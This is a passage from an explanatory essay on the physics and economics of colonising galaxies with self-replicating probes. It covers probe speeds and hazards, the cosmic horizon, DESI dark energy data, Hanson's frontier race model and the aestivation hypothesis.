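If half of the mass becomes probes, they can travel at 0.87*c*, and if only a tenth does, they can reach 0.995*c*. A civilisation that wants the extra speed therefore has to give up most of its probes. These speeds assume that the rest of the mass is converted perfectly into energy, which no one knows how to do. Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy, and at that rate less than 1 per cent of the mass could become probes travelling at 0.87*c*.

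Braking sets a second limit. The best possible rocket turns all its fuel into light, with an exhaust speed of *c*. Sandberg calculates that even a probe with this photon rocket must launch with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to stop from γ = 2 (0.87*c*), and 19.9 times to stop from γ = 10 (0.995*c*). For high speeds the ratio is close to 2γ. These ratios are manageable, so very fast travel is mainly a problem for civilisations with worse engines.

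Dust is more troublesome because nobody knows exactly how much there is. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an unshielded probe that could survive a grenade blast. At 0.99*c*, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. If a probe with cross-section *A* travels a distance *d* through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, about e^(dAρ) probes are needed for one to get through. For their longest trips this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. If large grains were ten times more common, the exponent would be ten times bigger and about 700 trillion probes would be needed. They say this would make it problematic to get beyond the local group of galaxies.

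They keep the number down by packing every probe into a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. This may be possible for a five-kilogram probe. A 35-ton uranium probe with that cross-section would be 18 kilometres long, so a heavy probe would need to survive impacts instead of avoiding them.

Sandberg calculates his own dust limit on a probe's speed by comparing the energy of an impact with the energy needed to break every chemical bond in the probe, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. For a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, the limit is 0.13*c* for a probe of 30 grams, 0.63*c* for one of a kilogram, and more than 0.9999*c* for one of a ton. Typical interstellar grains are millions of times lighter and would hardly matter. The risk comes from rare large grains, which Sandberg notes may be more common than the standard models assume, as recent results suggest.

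Even thin gas becomes dangerous radiation at these speeds. A probe crossing ordinary interstellar gas at γ = 2 is hit by protons carrying 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. At γ = 3, the figure rises to 150 kilowatts per square metre. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, but a metre-long rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre could travel at up to γ = 96, because it hits little gas and has a large surface from which to radiate heat. Damage inside the probe could set a lower speed limit than melting does.

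Gas and dust are much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching at other galaxies directly from the sun may not be feasible. The probes might first have to set up staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. At 0.5*c*, a trip of 3,000 parsecs takes about 20,000 years. The main launch could be that much later than the six-hour figure implies, but this delay is short compared with a flight of millions of years.

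### Will it still work when it gets there?

The payload lands on an asteroid or planet, unfolds solar collectors, and starts making the equipment to make everything else. Armstrong and Sandberg picture a payload that crawls like a centipede and extracts minerals as roots do. It builds its own Dyson swarm, then sends probes to every star in the galaxy at almost the same time. Two or three generations of probes are enough to claim nearly every star within reach.

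The acorn comparison makes this sound easier than it is, because an acorn grows with soil, air and water around it and only has to make an oak. Binder points out that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. Biology shows that fast copying is possible and that tiny seeds can build big things, but no organism turns bare rock into mirrors, lasers and computers. Doubts about this step persist, for example in Marinko's *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). A replicator could still start a wave if it needed a tonne of equipment instead of 30 grams, but not if it needed regular deliveries of parts from home.

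I worry more about reliability than copying, because engineers can test a replicator on an asteroid but cannot test a machine for a million years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe can stay inert between stars, it can probably stay inert for the longer trip between galaxies, and they assume it can repair minor damage. Time dilation helps, since a probe crossing a billion light-years at 0.99*c* would age only about 140 million years, ignoring the expansion of space. But that is still a very long time for a machine that has to restart and work on arrival. The spare probes protect against dust, which destroys probes one at a time, but forty copies of the same design could all fail from the same slow chemical change.

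### The ship and the frontier

A fast ship doesn't guarantee a fast frontier. If settlers travel a distance *d* at speed *v* and spend a time *t* at each stop before launching again, the frontier moves at

d ÷ (d/v + t).

When the stops are close together, spending less time at each one speeds up the frontier far more than faster ships do. Suppose colonisers travel five light-years at a time at 0.5*c* and need 40 years at each star to build up industry. Each hop then takes 50 years, including 10 years of flight, so the frontier moves at 0.1*c*. Ships travelling at 0.99*c* would raise this only to 0.11*c*. If colonisers instead needed 500 years at each star, the copying time of Freitas's replicator, the frontier would slow to about 0.01*c* and take some ten million years to cross the Milky Way.

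Stops hardly slow a wave travelling between galaxies. A 40-year stop adds only 40 years to the two million years it takes to fly a million light-years at 0.5*c*. Armstrong and Sandberg's model avoids most stops by sending each probe straight to its target, so the frontier moves at nearly the speed of the ships, even inside a galaxy. In older, much slower models, settlers took 50 million to a billion years to fill the galactic disc.

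However, direct flights need probes that last the whole trip. Settlers whose machines wore out after ten thousand years could still spread from star to star, because most hops take only decades. They would have great trouble reaching Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light-years away with few places to stop on the way. So a wave of such probes might fill the Milky Way at a tenth of the speed of light and then stay there.

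On the longest journeys, stopping can make the frontier faster. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, and a stop lets it refuel and return to full speed. Sandberg reports that probes launched at 0.5*c* get 86 per cent farther if they stop to refuel every billion years. At 0.8*c*, the gain is 60 per cent. Probes travelling very close to *c* gain much less.

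## How much of the universe could it reach?

Most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already out of reach, however good the probes become. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anything leaving Earth today could reach less than 5 per cent of them.

### Why there is an edge

Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to its size today, so a = 1 now and a = 2 when distances between far-off galaxies have doubled. At scale a, light needs a whole year to cross 1/a light-years of comoving distance. The total it can ever cross, starting now, is

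D = c ∫ dt/a(t), from today to the infinite future.

If a grows slowly enough, the sum grows without limit and a light signal eventually reaches every galaxy. If the expansion keeps accelerating, D is finite, and cosmologists call it the *event horizon*. An event horizon exists only in an accelerating universe (*Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2*, 2026).

The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, attributes the acceleration to *dark energy*, an unknown form of energy that fills space and never thins out. In this model, space will eventually double in size every 12 billion years. If it already did so, D would be 12 ÷ ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. Space currently grows slightly faster than that in proportion to its size, so Ord's figure is lower, at 16.5 billion. Sandberg uses 4.71 billion parsecs, which is 15.4 billion light-years. Ord's and Sandberg's figures differ mainly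 because they rely on different measurements. Armstrong and Sandberg took dark energy to be 73 per cent of the universe's energy, while Ord used later data that put it at 69 per cent, with a slower expansion today.

The *observable universe* is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light-years. Light from its edge set out soon after the Big Bang, when the gaps between regions were smaller and easier to cross. A probe leaving now has to cross much wider gaps, which will keep growing as it travels. Light that set out soon after the Big Bang has already covered about three quarters of the comoving distance it will ever cover.

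Some galaxies that are receding faster than light can still be reached, because the space a signal has already crossed keeps expanding behind it and carries it outward. Galaxies recede that fast if they are more than 14.4 billion light-years away, and about a third of the reachable universe by volume lies beyond that distance.

### Counting the galaxies and stars

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far a probe would get if it launched once and then coasted. The star figures in the last column come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives none for 0.8*c*:

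| Launch speed | Farthest distance (billion parsecs) | In billion light-years | Bright galaxies within range | Stars within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1.24 | 4.0 | 116 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.8*c* | 2.33 | 7.6 | 762 million | – |
| 0.99*c* | 4.09 | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The distances are limits that a probe approaches over infinite time. The galaxy counts are about 10 per cent higher than the paper's stated density implies, which hardly matters at this level of precision.

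Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in the whole region inside the horizon, nearly five times Armstrong and Sandberg's count for 0.99*c*. Part of the difference is volume, since Ord's region extends as far as light could travel and he places the horizon slightly farther away. The larger part arises because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, while Ord used a newer survey estimate that includes many small, faint ones and gives more than twice as many galaxies in the same volume. The amount of material in the two estimates differs much less.

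Estimates of the number of reachable stars vary more. Bostrom's figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts if each galaxy has about 50 billion stars, a fifth of the number in the Milky Way. Arbital's reference entry *Cosmic endowment* gives a total of 4 × 10²⁰. Sandberg uses 10²², and Ord gives a range from 10²¹ to 10²³.

Ord's own figures for mass support the low end. He estimates the mass-energy inside the horizon at around 10⁵³ kilograms, of which 31 per cent is matter. About 98 per cent of that matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or extremely thin gas between the galaxies. That leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms for stars and everything else. Ord takes the average star to have half the sun's mass, so this is enough for about 6 × 10²⁰ stars. The true number of stars could be about twice as high, because 10⁵³ is a rounded figure, but 10²² looks hard to justify.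 It would also require Ord's 20 billion galaxies, many of them small, to average twice as many stars as the Milky Way.

### Why slow probes fall so far short

A probe that held a steady 0.5*c* would get half as far as light does. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the probe could reach an eighth as many galaxies. Speed matters even more for coasting probes. In the table, going from 0.5*c* to 0.99*c* multiplies the number of galaxies they could reach by 36, whereas the cube law would give a factor of about eight.

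This happens because expansion reduces the momentum of anything that coasts. A probe's momentum is proportional to γv and falls as 1/a, so a probe launched at 0.5*c* has lost half its momentum by the time space has doubled in size, and it then passes the surrounding galaxies at only 0.28*c*. A probe launched at 0.99*c* loses the same share of momentum but is still moving at 0.96*c*, because close to the speed of light a large change in momentum makes little difference to speed. The slower probe is therefore held back both by the widening gaps ahead of it and by its own falling speed.

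Stops to relaunch make up most of this loss. By Sandberg's figures, a stop every billion years extends the reach of a 0.5*c* wave from 1.24 to 2.31 billion parsecs, which gives it more than six times the volume. Relaunching continually would add little more, with a limit of 2.36 billion. In shares of the volume inside the 4.71-billion-parsec horizon, the figures work out as follows:

| Speed | One launch, then coasting | Relaunching every billion years | Steady speed throughout |
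|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1.8% | 12% | 12.5% |
| 0.8*c* | 12% | 50% | 51% |
| 0.99*c* | 65% | – | 97% |

A wave of probes that relaunches at 0.5*c* gets almost exactly as far as one at 0.8*c* that doesn't relaunch. So a civilisation with mediocre engines and reliable replicators could reach as far as one with much better engines whose probes work only once. Relaunching also uses few resources, because only one probe, plus spares to cover losses, has to continue from each stop, and it can draw on local material. Sandberg suggests stops about 100 million parsecs apart, roughly the width of the large voids between concentrations of galaxies. At 0.5*c*, each flight would take about 650 million years, well within the billion-year interval.

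Reaching these galaxies is difficult because the machinery has to work again and again. Ord estimates that a wave moving at a steady speed takes 30 billion years to arrive at half the galaxies it will ever reach, 60 billion to arrive at 90 per cent, and 100 billion to arrive at 99 per cent. A line of probes that stopped every billion years would have to rebuild and relaunch about thirty times to get through the first half. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of failing for good, only about one line in five would get that far. A branching wave can survive such failures because a neighbouring line can settle a region where another has failed, unless all the copies share the same defect.

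The calculation doesn't hold at very low speeds. Below about 0.02*c*, a wave doesn't travel far enough for the clumping of galaxies to average out, so its reach depends on which galaxies lie nearby. Below about 0.002*c*, a probe starting from Earth's position would not escape the Milky Way's gravity.

### What a year of delay loses

Each year of delay shrinks the radius that light could reach by about one light-year, because light that leaves a year late misses the light-year it would have crossed in that time. The reachable sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, so it loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. Ord puts the loss at three galaxies a year. This is an average, because galaxies bound together in a cluster go out of range together. A wave launched at 0.99*c* would lose slightly less than one bright galaxy per year of delay.

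In Ord's table, a delay of a million years loses about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent, a billion years about 20 per cent and ten billion years about 80 per cent. The proportions are nearly the same for any speed above 0.02*c*. The long delays in building and launching described earlier therefore make very little difference to how many galaxies could be reached. Waiting 11,400 years to launch 500-ton replicators would lose about two millionths of them.

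A slower wave loses far more. A wave that coasts at 0.8*c* instead of 0.99*c* loses 82 per cent of the galaxies, about as many as with a ten-billion-year delay, and one that coasts at 0.5*c* loses 97 per cent. Even if both waves relaunch often enough to keep their speed, one at 0.8*c* reaches only about half as many galaxies as one at 0.99*c*. Making a steady wave 1 per cent slower loses 3 per cent of its galaxies, the same as a delay of around 150 million years.

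Ord says that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the spacecraft's speed by one part in five billion. For a wave at steady speed, the break-even point is about three times lower. The reachable volume scales with the cube of both the speed and the distance to the horizon, so a speed gain of one part in 16.5 billion makes up for the lost light-year. This comparison considers only how many galaxies come within range. An agent that expected competition, or cared about arriving early, would have other reasons to hurry.

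### Reachable, but not together

A wave could settle billions of galaxies without its owners ever being able to pool the galaxies' resources. Expansion doesn't pull apart objects that gravity holds tightly enough, but the Milky Way is bound only to the other 54 or so galaxies of the Local Group. In roughly 150 billion years, every other galaxy will be beyond the range of any signal or ship from here. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at about the same time. Even the Virgo Supercluster, the subject of Bostrom's 2003 estimate, will break up into isolated groups and clusters.

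Some of the islands will be larger than ours. The Virgo cluster contains about 1,000 galaxies, and Sandberg notes that some superclusters, typically less than 20 million parsecs across, will also hold together. An agent that wanted as much matter as possible in one place could move to a large cluster before the expansion of space put it out of reach.

It could also try to bring matter home. Nothing can return from beyond about 8.2 billion light-years, half the distance to the horizon, so it could collect matter from at most around two billion galaxies. The realistic limit must be much lower, because matter moving at 0.5*c* has kinetic energy equal to 15 per cent of its mass-energy, while fusing hydrogen releases only 0.7 per cent. An agent relying on fusion would burn far more matter than it delivered, and slower transport would work only for nearby galaxies.

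Information travels home more easily, but its range is also limited. Suppose a founder sends out a wave of probes at a steady 0.5*c* and each colony reports back by light signal. Reports can reach the founder from up to 5.5 billion light-years away, while the wave reaches 8.25 billion. The founder would never hear from about 70 per cent of the galaxies its probes had settled.

How much this isolation matters depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants as many copies of something as possible, wherever they are, could use every reachable galaxy, even if the galaxies later lost contact with one another. An agent with a single connected project, such as the brain a billion light-years across that Olson imagines, would have to finish it before cosmic expansion cut its parts off from one another. If the project had to last, it would have to fit within one gravitationally bound cluster, and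 the agent might then be able to use thousands of galaxies instead of billions.

### Would weakening dark energy move the horizon?

All of these distances assume that dark energy stays constant. Since 2024, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, has produced tentative evidence that it is weakening. Galaxies are slightly more likely to lie about 500 million light-years apart than they would be if they were scattered at random, a pattern left over from the early universe. DESI's researchers measure how large that spacing appears at different distances, and so at different times in the past, to infer how quickly space was expanding.

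The key quantity is *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Dark energy with a constant density has w = −1. As Ord explains, if w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion continues to accelerate and a horizon still limits which galaxies a probe can reach. If w stays above −1/3, there is no limit on the number of galaxies it can reach. If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what is called the Big Rip.

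Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, gives the results from DESI's first three years of data. On their own, the DESI measurements differ by 2.3σ from what constant dark energy would predict. Adding data on the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, raises the discrepancy to 3.1σ. Including exploding stars too puts it between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which catalogue the analysts use. A 3σ discrepancy would arise by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists normally wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.

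*DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) describes the combined data with a formula in which w changes steadily as space grows. With the paper's approximate values, the formula reduces to w = a − 1.7, where a is the size of space relative to today. w is therefore −0.7 today, passes −1/3 when space is 37 per cent larger, and then rises forever. Taken literally, the formula implies that the acceleration ends in about four billion years and the horizon disappears.

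But that prediction comes almost entirely from the shape of the formula, because the observations cover the past and many different futures fit them. *DESI Dark Secrets* itself calls the formula's long-run behaviour odd and explores physical models that fit the same history without it. *Interpreting DESI's evidence for evolving dark energy* (2024) also points out a suspicious coincidence in the best-fitting models, where dark energy reaches its highest density ever during the period the survey can observe.

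Later evidence has not settled whether dark energy is constant. In August 2026, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported that a new result had shifted some of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. That November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a different, 20-year galaxy survey also didn't quite fit the standard theory. DESI's analysis of its full five years of data should come out in 2027.

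If dark energy is really weakening, the reachable universe is probably larger than the standard figures imply. If w stayed at −0.7 from now on, with today's expansion rate and matter making up 30 per cent of the total energy density, the horizon would be about 30 billion light-years away and enclose six times the standard volume. A year's delay would then lose only about one part in ten billion of that volume. If w rose above −1/3 for good, delay would put no galaxy permanently out of range. Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before a probe could reach it, and other civilisations would eventually be in the way.

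Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe's expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch". This would bring galaxies closer together but limit the time available to every coloniser.

The uncertainty about dark energy matters least for the nearest galaxies. At Ord's galaxy density, nearly four million lie within a billion light-years of Earth, and a colonisation wave travelling at 0.5*c* could reach them in little more than two billion years, before the futures that fit the DESI data diverge very far. The uncertainty mostly affects the billions of galaxies farther away.

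## Would the wave use up what it took?

A wave of colonisers could settle billions of galaxies and leave most of their matter unchanged, or it could burn much of that matter to keep moving. People describe both as "consuming" galaxies, and the word covers several kinds of loss.

The expansion uses up some matter and energy in launchers, probes and the fuel that stops the probes. Nobody gets this back, including the colonisers. Other resources go to whatever the owners want, such as computers, cities or paperclips. Everyone else loses the use of them, but whether that is bad depends on what the owners build. Some energy also spreads out as starlight or waste heat until nobody can use it. This happens even without colonisers, because stars shine into empty space.

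Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime. An agent that could turn matter completely into energy would therefore lose almost nothing by arriving after the star had burned out. An agent that relied on fusion would lose more, because a star uses up at least a tenth of the energy it could have yielded through fusion.

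Which resource the colonisers use up also matters. Nearly all the matter within reach is dark matter or thin gas. For a probe launched at 0.99*c*, Sandberg and colleagues put the share in stars at 0.8 per cent and the share in planets, asteroids and other solid bodies at about 0.001 per cent. So a wave could dismantle every solid body it reached and still have used less than a five-hundredth of the combined mass of stars and solid bodies.

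### A race for unowned stars

The main argument that colonisers would waste what they took comes from Hanson's 1998 model, in which whoever sustains the highest average speed ends up holding the frontier. The model treats space as empty except for *oases*, such as stars, where a colony can grow. A colony begins when a *seed*, Hanson's word for a self-replicating probe, lands at an unoccupied oasis. The colony grows for a time s, then turns what it has built into N new seeds and launches them. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first owns the oasis, since nobody could enforce any other claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

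Many seeds fail on the way. If a colony has to launch A seeds for one to survive a trip of length x, then it has G = N/A surviving successors on average. One generation takes a time T, made up of the growing time s, the flight time x/v and a delay for stopping. Colonists at the frontier choose their speed, distance, waiting time and type of seed so as to

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

A lineage whose colonies have G below 1 is dying out. If G is above 1, a colony's seeds could fly a little farther or leave a little earlier and still produce one successor, and lineages that did this would outpace those that didn't. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier exactly one seed per colony survives on average, however many the colony launches.

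As a toy example, suppose a colony takes 100 years to build 1,000 seeds, the seeds fly at 0.5*c*, and half of those still working fail every ten light-years. This ignores the time the seeds need to stop.

| Length of trip (light-years) | Survivors per 1,000 seeds | Years per generation | Speed of the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 200 | 0.25*c* |
| 100 | 1 | 300 | 0.33*c* |
| 110 | 0.5 | 320 | 0.34*c*, until it dies out |

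Colonists who make 50-light-year trips have 31 successors each, so they can multiply quickly, but colonists who make 100-light-year trips reach every distant star before them, despite losing 999 of every 1,000 seeds. After 3,000 years, the first group is 750 light-years from home and the second is 1,000 light-years out.

Extra material speeds these colonists up very little. With 2,000 seeds, a colony could make the 110-light-year trip and still expect one survivor, but its lineage would move only 3 per cent faster, even if the second thousand took no extra time to build. Frontier colonists would use the extra material anyway, since a 3 per cent lead is enough to reach the next star first. They would also put far more resources into each seed to make it tougher. If seeds failed half as often per light-year, 32 of them would do the work of 1,000, so a colony would be willing to use about 32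 times as many resources on each one. In Hanson's example, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are worth a trillion plain ones.

### What the fire leaves behind

Hanson thinks a colonised region could contain vast amounts of unused material, although the title of his paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, suggests that nothing would be left. In the paper's model, frontier colonists have a reason to ignore many resources.

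In the toy example, a colony that waits for its second thousand seeds gains ten light-years of range. The frontier, moving at a third of *c*, takes 30 years to cover that distance, and the seeds take 20. Because of this ten-year difference, the colony should stay as long as its stock of seeds doubles in under ten years, and leave when growth becomes slower than that. The wave therefore leaves behind resources that support only slow growth. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

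By the same reasoning, colonists with these priorities would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here began to slow, because until then they would gain more by waiting. This is the opposite of the usual picture of a race in which everyone leaves as early as possible.

Hanson suggests that capturing most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, might be too slow to interest frontier colonists. This is doubtful for starlight, because on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for Mercury, the stock of collectors doubles about every six months. Overheating would slow this down, but possibly not enough to make colonists skip it. But lifting the sun's material out of its own gravity would take the sun's entire output for 20 million years or more, and no frontier colonist would wait that long. So a wave of this kind might strip the planets and asteroids and leave the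 stars, which contain hundreds of times more mass.

Whether the leftover resources get used depends on whether some colonists stay behind or others arrive later. Hanson's 1998 paper says that slower waves with different priorities could follow the first and use what it had skipped. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson argues that if everyone cared only about the frontier, colonists would abandon each oasis once its resources no longer supported fast growth, leaving little but wreckage behind them. However, a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny share of its resources to people who settle down at oases far behind the frontier. If a few colonists remain at every oasis, or at a few oases from which they later resettle the deserted ones nearby, the region turns "from dead and empty to lively and full".

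Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so the people who stayed there would decide how most of the resources were used. Hanson thinks their habits could be more or less arbitrary, because competition selects only weakly against staying put. They might use the resources to build good lives or to make paperclips. He also assumes that they could hold their oases against later arrivals, which is a separate question. He claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

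### Locusts and Eudaimonians

Frontier colonists may have nothing to spare for anything except the race. A thought experiment tests whether anyone who cares about something else must therefore lose it, using two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The *Eudaimonians* want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the *Locusts* want only to expand as fast as possible.

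The Eudaimonians can do nearly as well as the Locusts by copying them for as long as the race lasts. Their probes carry one extra instruction, to start building good lives once there is nothing left to claim. This takes up almost no memory compared with the star charts, engineering designs and construction software that any probe needs. If it slowed the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years.

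A small disadvantage in speed matters more when the two sides start closer together. Suppose both waves move at steady speeds from homes a distance D apart, and one is a small fraction ε faster. The slower wave arrives first everywhere inside a ball about D/ε across, which contains its home, and the faster wave arrives first everywhere else. If the homes are ten light-years apart and the Locusts are 1 per cent faster, the Eudaimonians get a ball only 1,000 light-years across and lose almost everything. If the Locusts are faster by one part in a trillion, the ball is ten trillion light-years across. That is far larger than the reachable universe, so the two sides split the reachable universe almost equally.

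When two civilisations start ten light-years apart, the slower one is at a serious disadvantage once the difference in speed reaches around one part in a few billion. Even a 1 per cent difference hardly changes how space is split between civilisations that start a billion light-years apart. The dangerous competitors are therefore those that start close to home, including factions from the same planet.

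One extra instruction might slow a wave by less than one part in a few billion, but good values could slow it in other ways. Eudaimonians might want to think carefully before each decision, or refuse to run control software that suffers. They might also insist on protecting fragile biological passengers, though they wouldn't have to bring any during the race.

The plan also depends on every probe keeping the instruction for billions of years. Animals pass on copying errors in every generation, and natural selection acts on those errors. Computers can compare several copies of an instruction and correct any that differ, so a lineage of probes could make errors extremely rare. If no probe ever changes its goals, no mutants that prioritise speed will arise and take over the frontier. Hanson's argument instead requires colonists' priorities to vary enough, and pass from parent to child reliably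 enough, for the fastest to win. Both arguments could be right about different waves. A single founder with good error correction would keep its goals, but if many founders started with different goals, the selection Hanson describes would continue until the fastest held the frontier.

### How much would speed take?

Selection needs many generations, and the number of generations depends on how far a probe can travel in one trip. Hanson assumes that nobody can build a probe that travels a million light-years reliably and quickly, so colonists have to stop often. With the 100-light-year trips of the toy example, they would need about 1,000 generations to cross the Milky Way. Sandberg assumes probes can go much farther. He suggests stops every 100 million parsecs (about 326 million light-years), so a wave would travel 7.5 billion light-years in only 23 generations, and selection would have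 much less opportunity to change the colonists.

Sandberg also calculates how much material a faster expansion would need. For a given number of probes of a given mass, launch energy is proportional to γ − 1. If colonisers first harvest the space around their home for fuel, the volume they need grows in the same proportion, and its radius grows only as the cube root:

r ∝ (γ − 1)^(1/3).

Going from γ = 2 to γ = 10 takes nine times as much material, but the radius of the harvested region only about doubles. Sandberg extends the calculation to γ = 100 million, a speed at which collisions with the cosmic microwave background would start to create new particles. The harvested region is then only 464 times wider than at γ = 2. If one solar system supplies enough material for γ = 2, reaching this speed would take 100 million, or 0.04 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way.

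One solar system converted perfectly into probes and energy could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10²² stars at about 0.96*c* (γ = 3.7). With fusion instead of perfect conversion, it could still send a few hundred tonnes per star. Sandberg concludes that powering a fast expansion uses a very small share of what the colonisers can reach.

An agent that needs all its resources in one place could burn most of the matter it reaches, while one that is content to use matter where it lies could burn almost none. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that sends out probes at nearly the speed of light and uses them to haul everything they can back to one supercluster. It would end up with about 2,700 times the supercluster's original mass, but this would be only 7.7 per cent of the matter within reach, because the rest would be used up in moving matter against the expansion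 of space. This calculation also assumes perfect engines and a way to use dark matter as fuel.

Sandberg allows that a race could still use up any amount of material if extra probes keep giving the racers an advantage. This could happen if dust destroys nearly every probe, or if rivals have both reached the highest speed their machines can survive. In the second case, neither can win by going faster, but each can send more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, in the hope that one gets through first.

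A simple calculation shows how much such a lottery might waste. Suppose that two equal rivals want a galaxy worth V to either of them, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the probes sent. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain

V·x/(x + y) − x.

When each of two rivals chooses its best response to what the other spends, each spends a quarter of the galaxy's value, V, so together they spend half of it. With ten equal rivals, the total rises to 90 per cent. A wave could therefore be very wasteful even though reaching each galaxy takes few resources.

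Most rivals would have a reason to avoid this. If they agreed which galaxies each would get, every galaxy would need only a few probes and everyone would have more left over. They would have to agree early, though. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over such large distances, so missing or badly chosen ground rules could lead to major waste.

Real Locusts would not sign an agreement to restrain expansion, because it works by letting each side save resources for something it values more, and Locusts value nothing more than expansion. Stopping them would mean preventing such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to launch. That would require close control over who can build what across a whole civilisation, which could easily become oppressive or stop people from learning and changing their minds.

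Locusts' advantage depends on how much speed they could gain by burning what other colonisers would keep. A wave without rivals reaches about 3 per cent more galaxies by going 1 per cent faster, so colonisers who want to use the galaxies should give up at most about 3 per cent of their resources for that extra speed. Locusts would burn everything for it, and if they started close to the other colonisers, being 1 per cent faster would win them nearly all the galaxies. But Sandberg's limits from dust and radiation suggest that speed stops rising long before the material runs out. If so, Eudaimonians can reach the same top speed and keep nearly all their resources. On the present evidence, a wave that makes long trips would probably burn only a small part of what it took, but one that makes short trips, with many independent colonies, could burn much more.

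### Is energy worth more later?

An owner can also waste resources by using them too early. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the same energy would support far more computation in the distant future than today, because the universe is getting colder.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit of computer memory can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it puts it in a standard state whichever it was before, so two possible pasts lead to the same present. The laws of physics don't allow the difference between those pasts to disappear completely, so it has to end up somewhere outside the memory, as added disorder, or *entropy*. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T, the eraser has to release at least

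E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At the temperature of the cosmic microwave background today, 2.7 kelvin, it is about a hundred times less.

A computer can avoid most erasures by working *reversibly*, which means keeping enough information to run every step backwards. But errors still occur, and a computer that corrects them must erase its records of them or eventually run out of memory. An advanced civilisation would therefore always have some bits to erase.

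The background radiation cools as space expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will be colder than the extremely faint radiation associated with the cosmic horizon, which stays at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Erasing a bit would then take 10³⁰ times less energy than it does today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that Earth's mass alone, saved until then, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe now. They suggest that advanced civilisations might claim their territory early and then *aestivate*, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season. A civilisation of software could do this by switching itself off, and it would not experience the wait.

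If they are right, an impatient first wave could destroy nearly all the potential value of what it took, even if its goals were the best possible. The following year, Sandberg repeated the figure of 10³⁰ to warn about races that give people a reason to use resources early.

A civilisation could gain the full factor of 10³⁰ only by computing extremely slowly. Computers produce heat, and at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin a civilisation the size of a supercluster would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to radiate away. Matter may not last long enough for many of those waits. If protons decay after about 10³³ years, a civilisation that wanted to use up its supercluster before then would have to run at about 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. That is about 360,000 times colder than space is today, so by this reasoning it would gain a factor of several hundred thousand, which is large but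 far below 10³⁰.

### Does waiting really help?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the main step of the argument. Landauer's formula uses the temperature of whatever receives the entropy. Sandberg and colleagues assumed this would be the sky, but the entropy could go somewhere else.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. The heat flowing between them can run an engine, which can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the cold rock. This can continue until both rocks are at the same temperature. The number of bits the civilisation can erase depends on how far the rocks started from that common temperature, not on the temperature of the sky.

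The resource that runs out in this example is *negentropy*, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. Bennett and colleagues argue that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whether it is used today or in a trillion years. The universe now contains huge amounts of matter that is far from equilibrium and could absorb entropy in this way. In their small model, waiting helped only if the civilisation's energy store could supply a great deal of work but absorb almost no entropy, which isn't true of ordinary matter. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised the original argument fairly.

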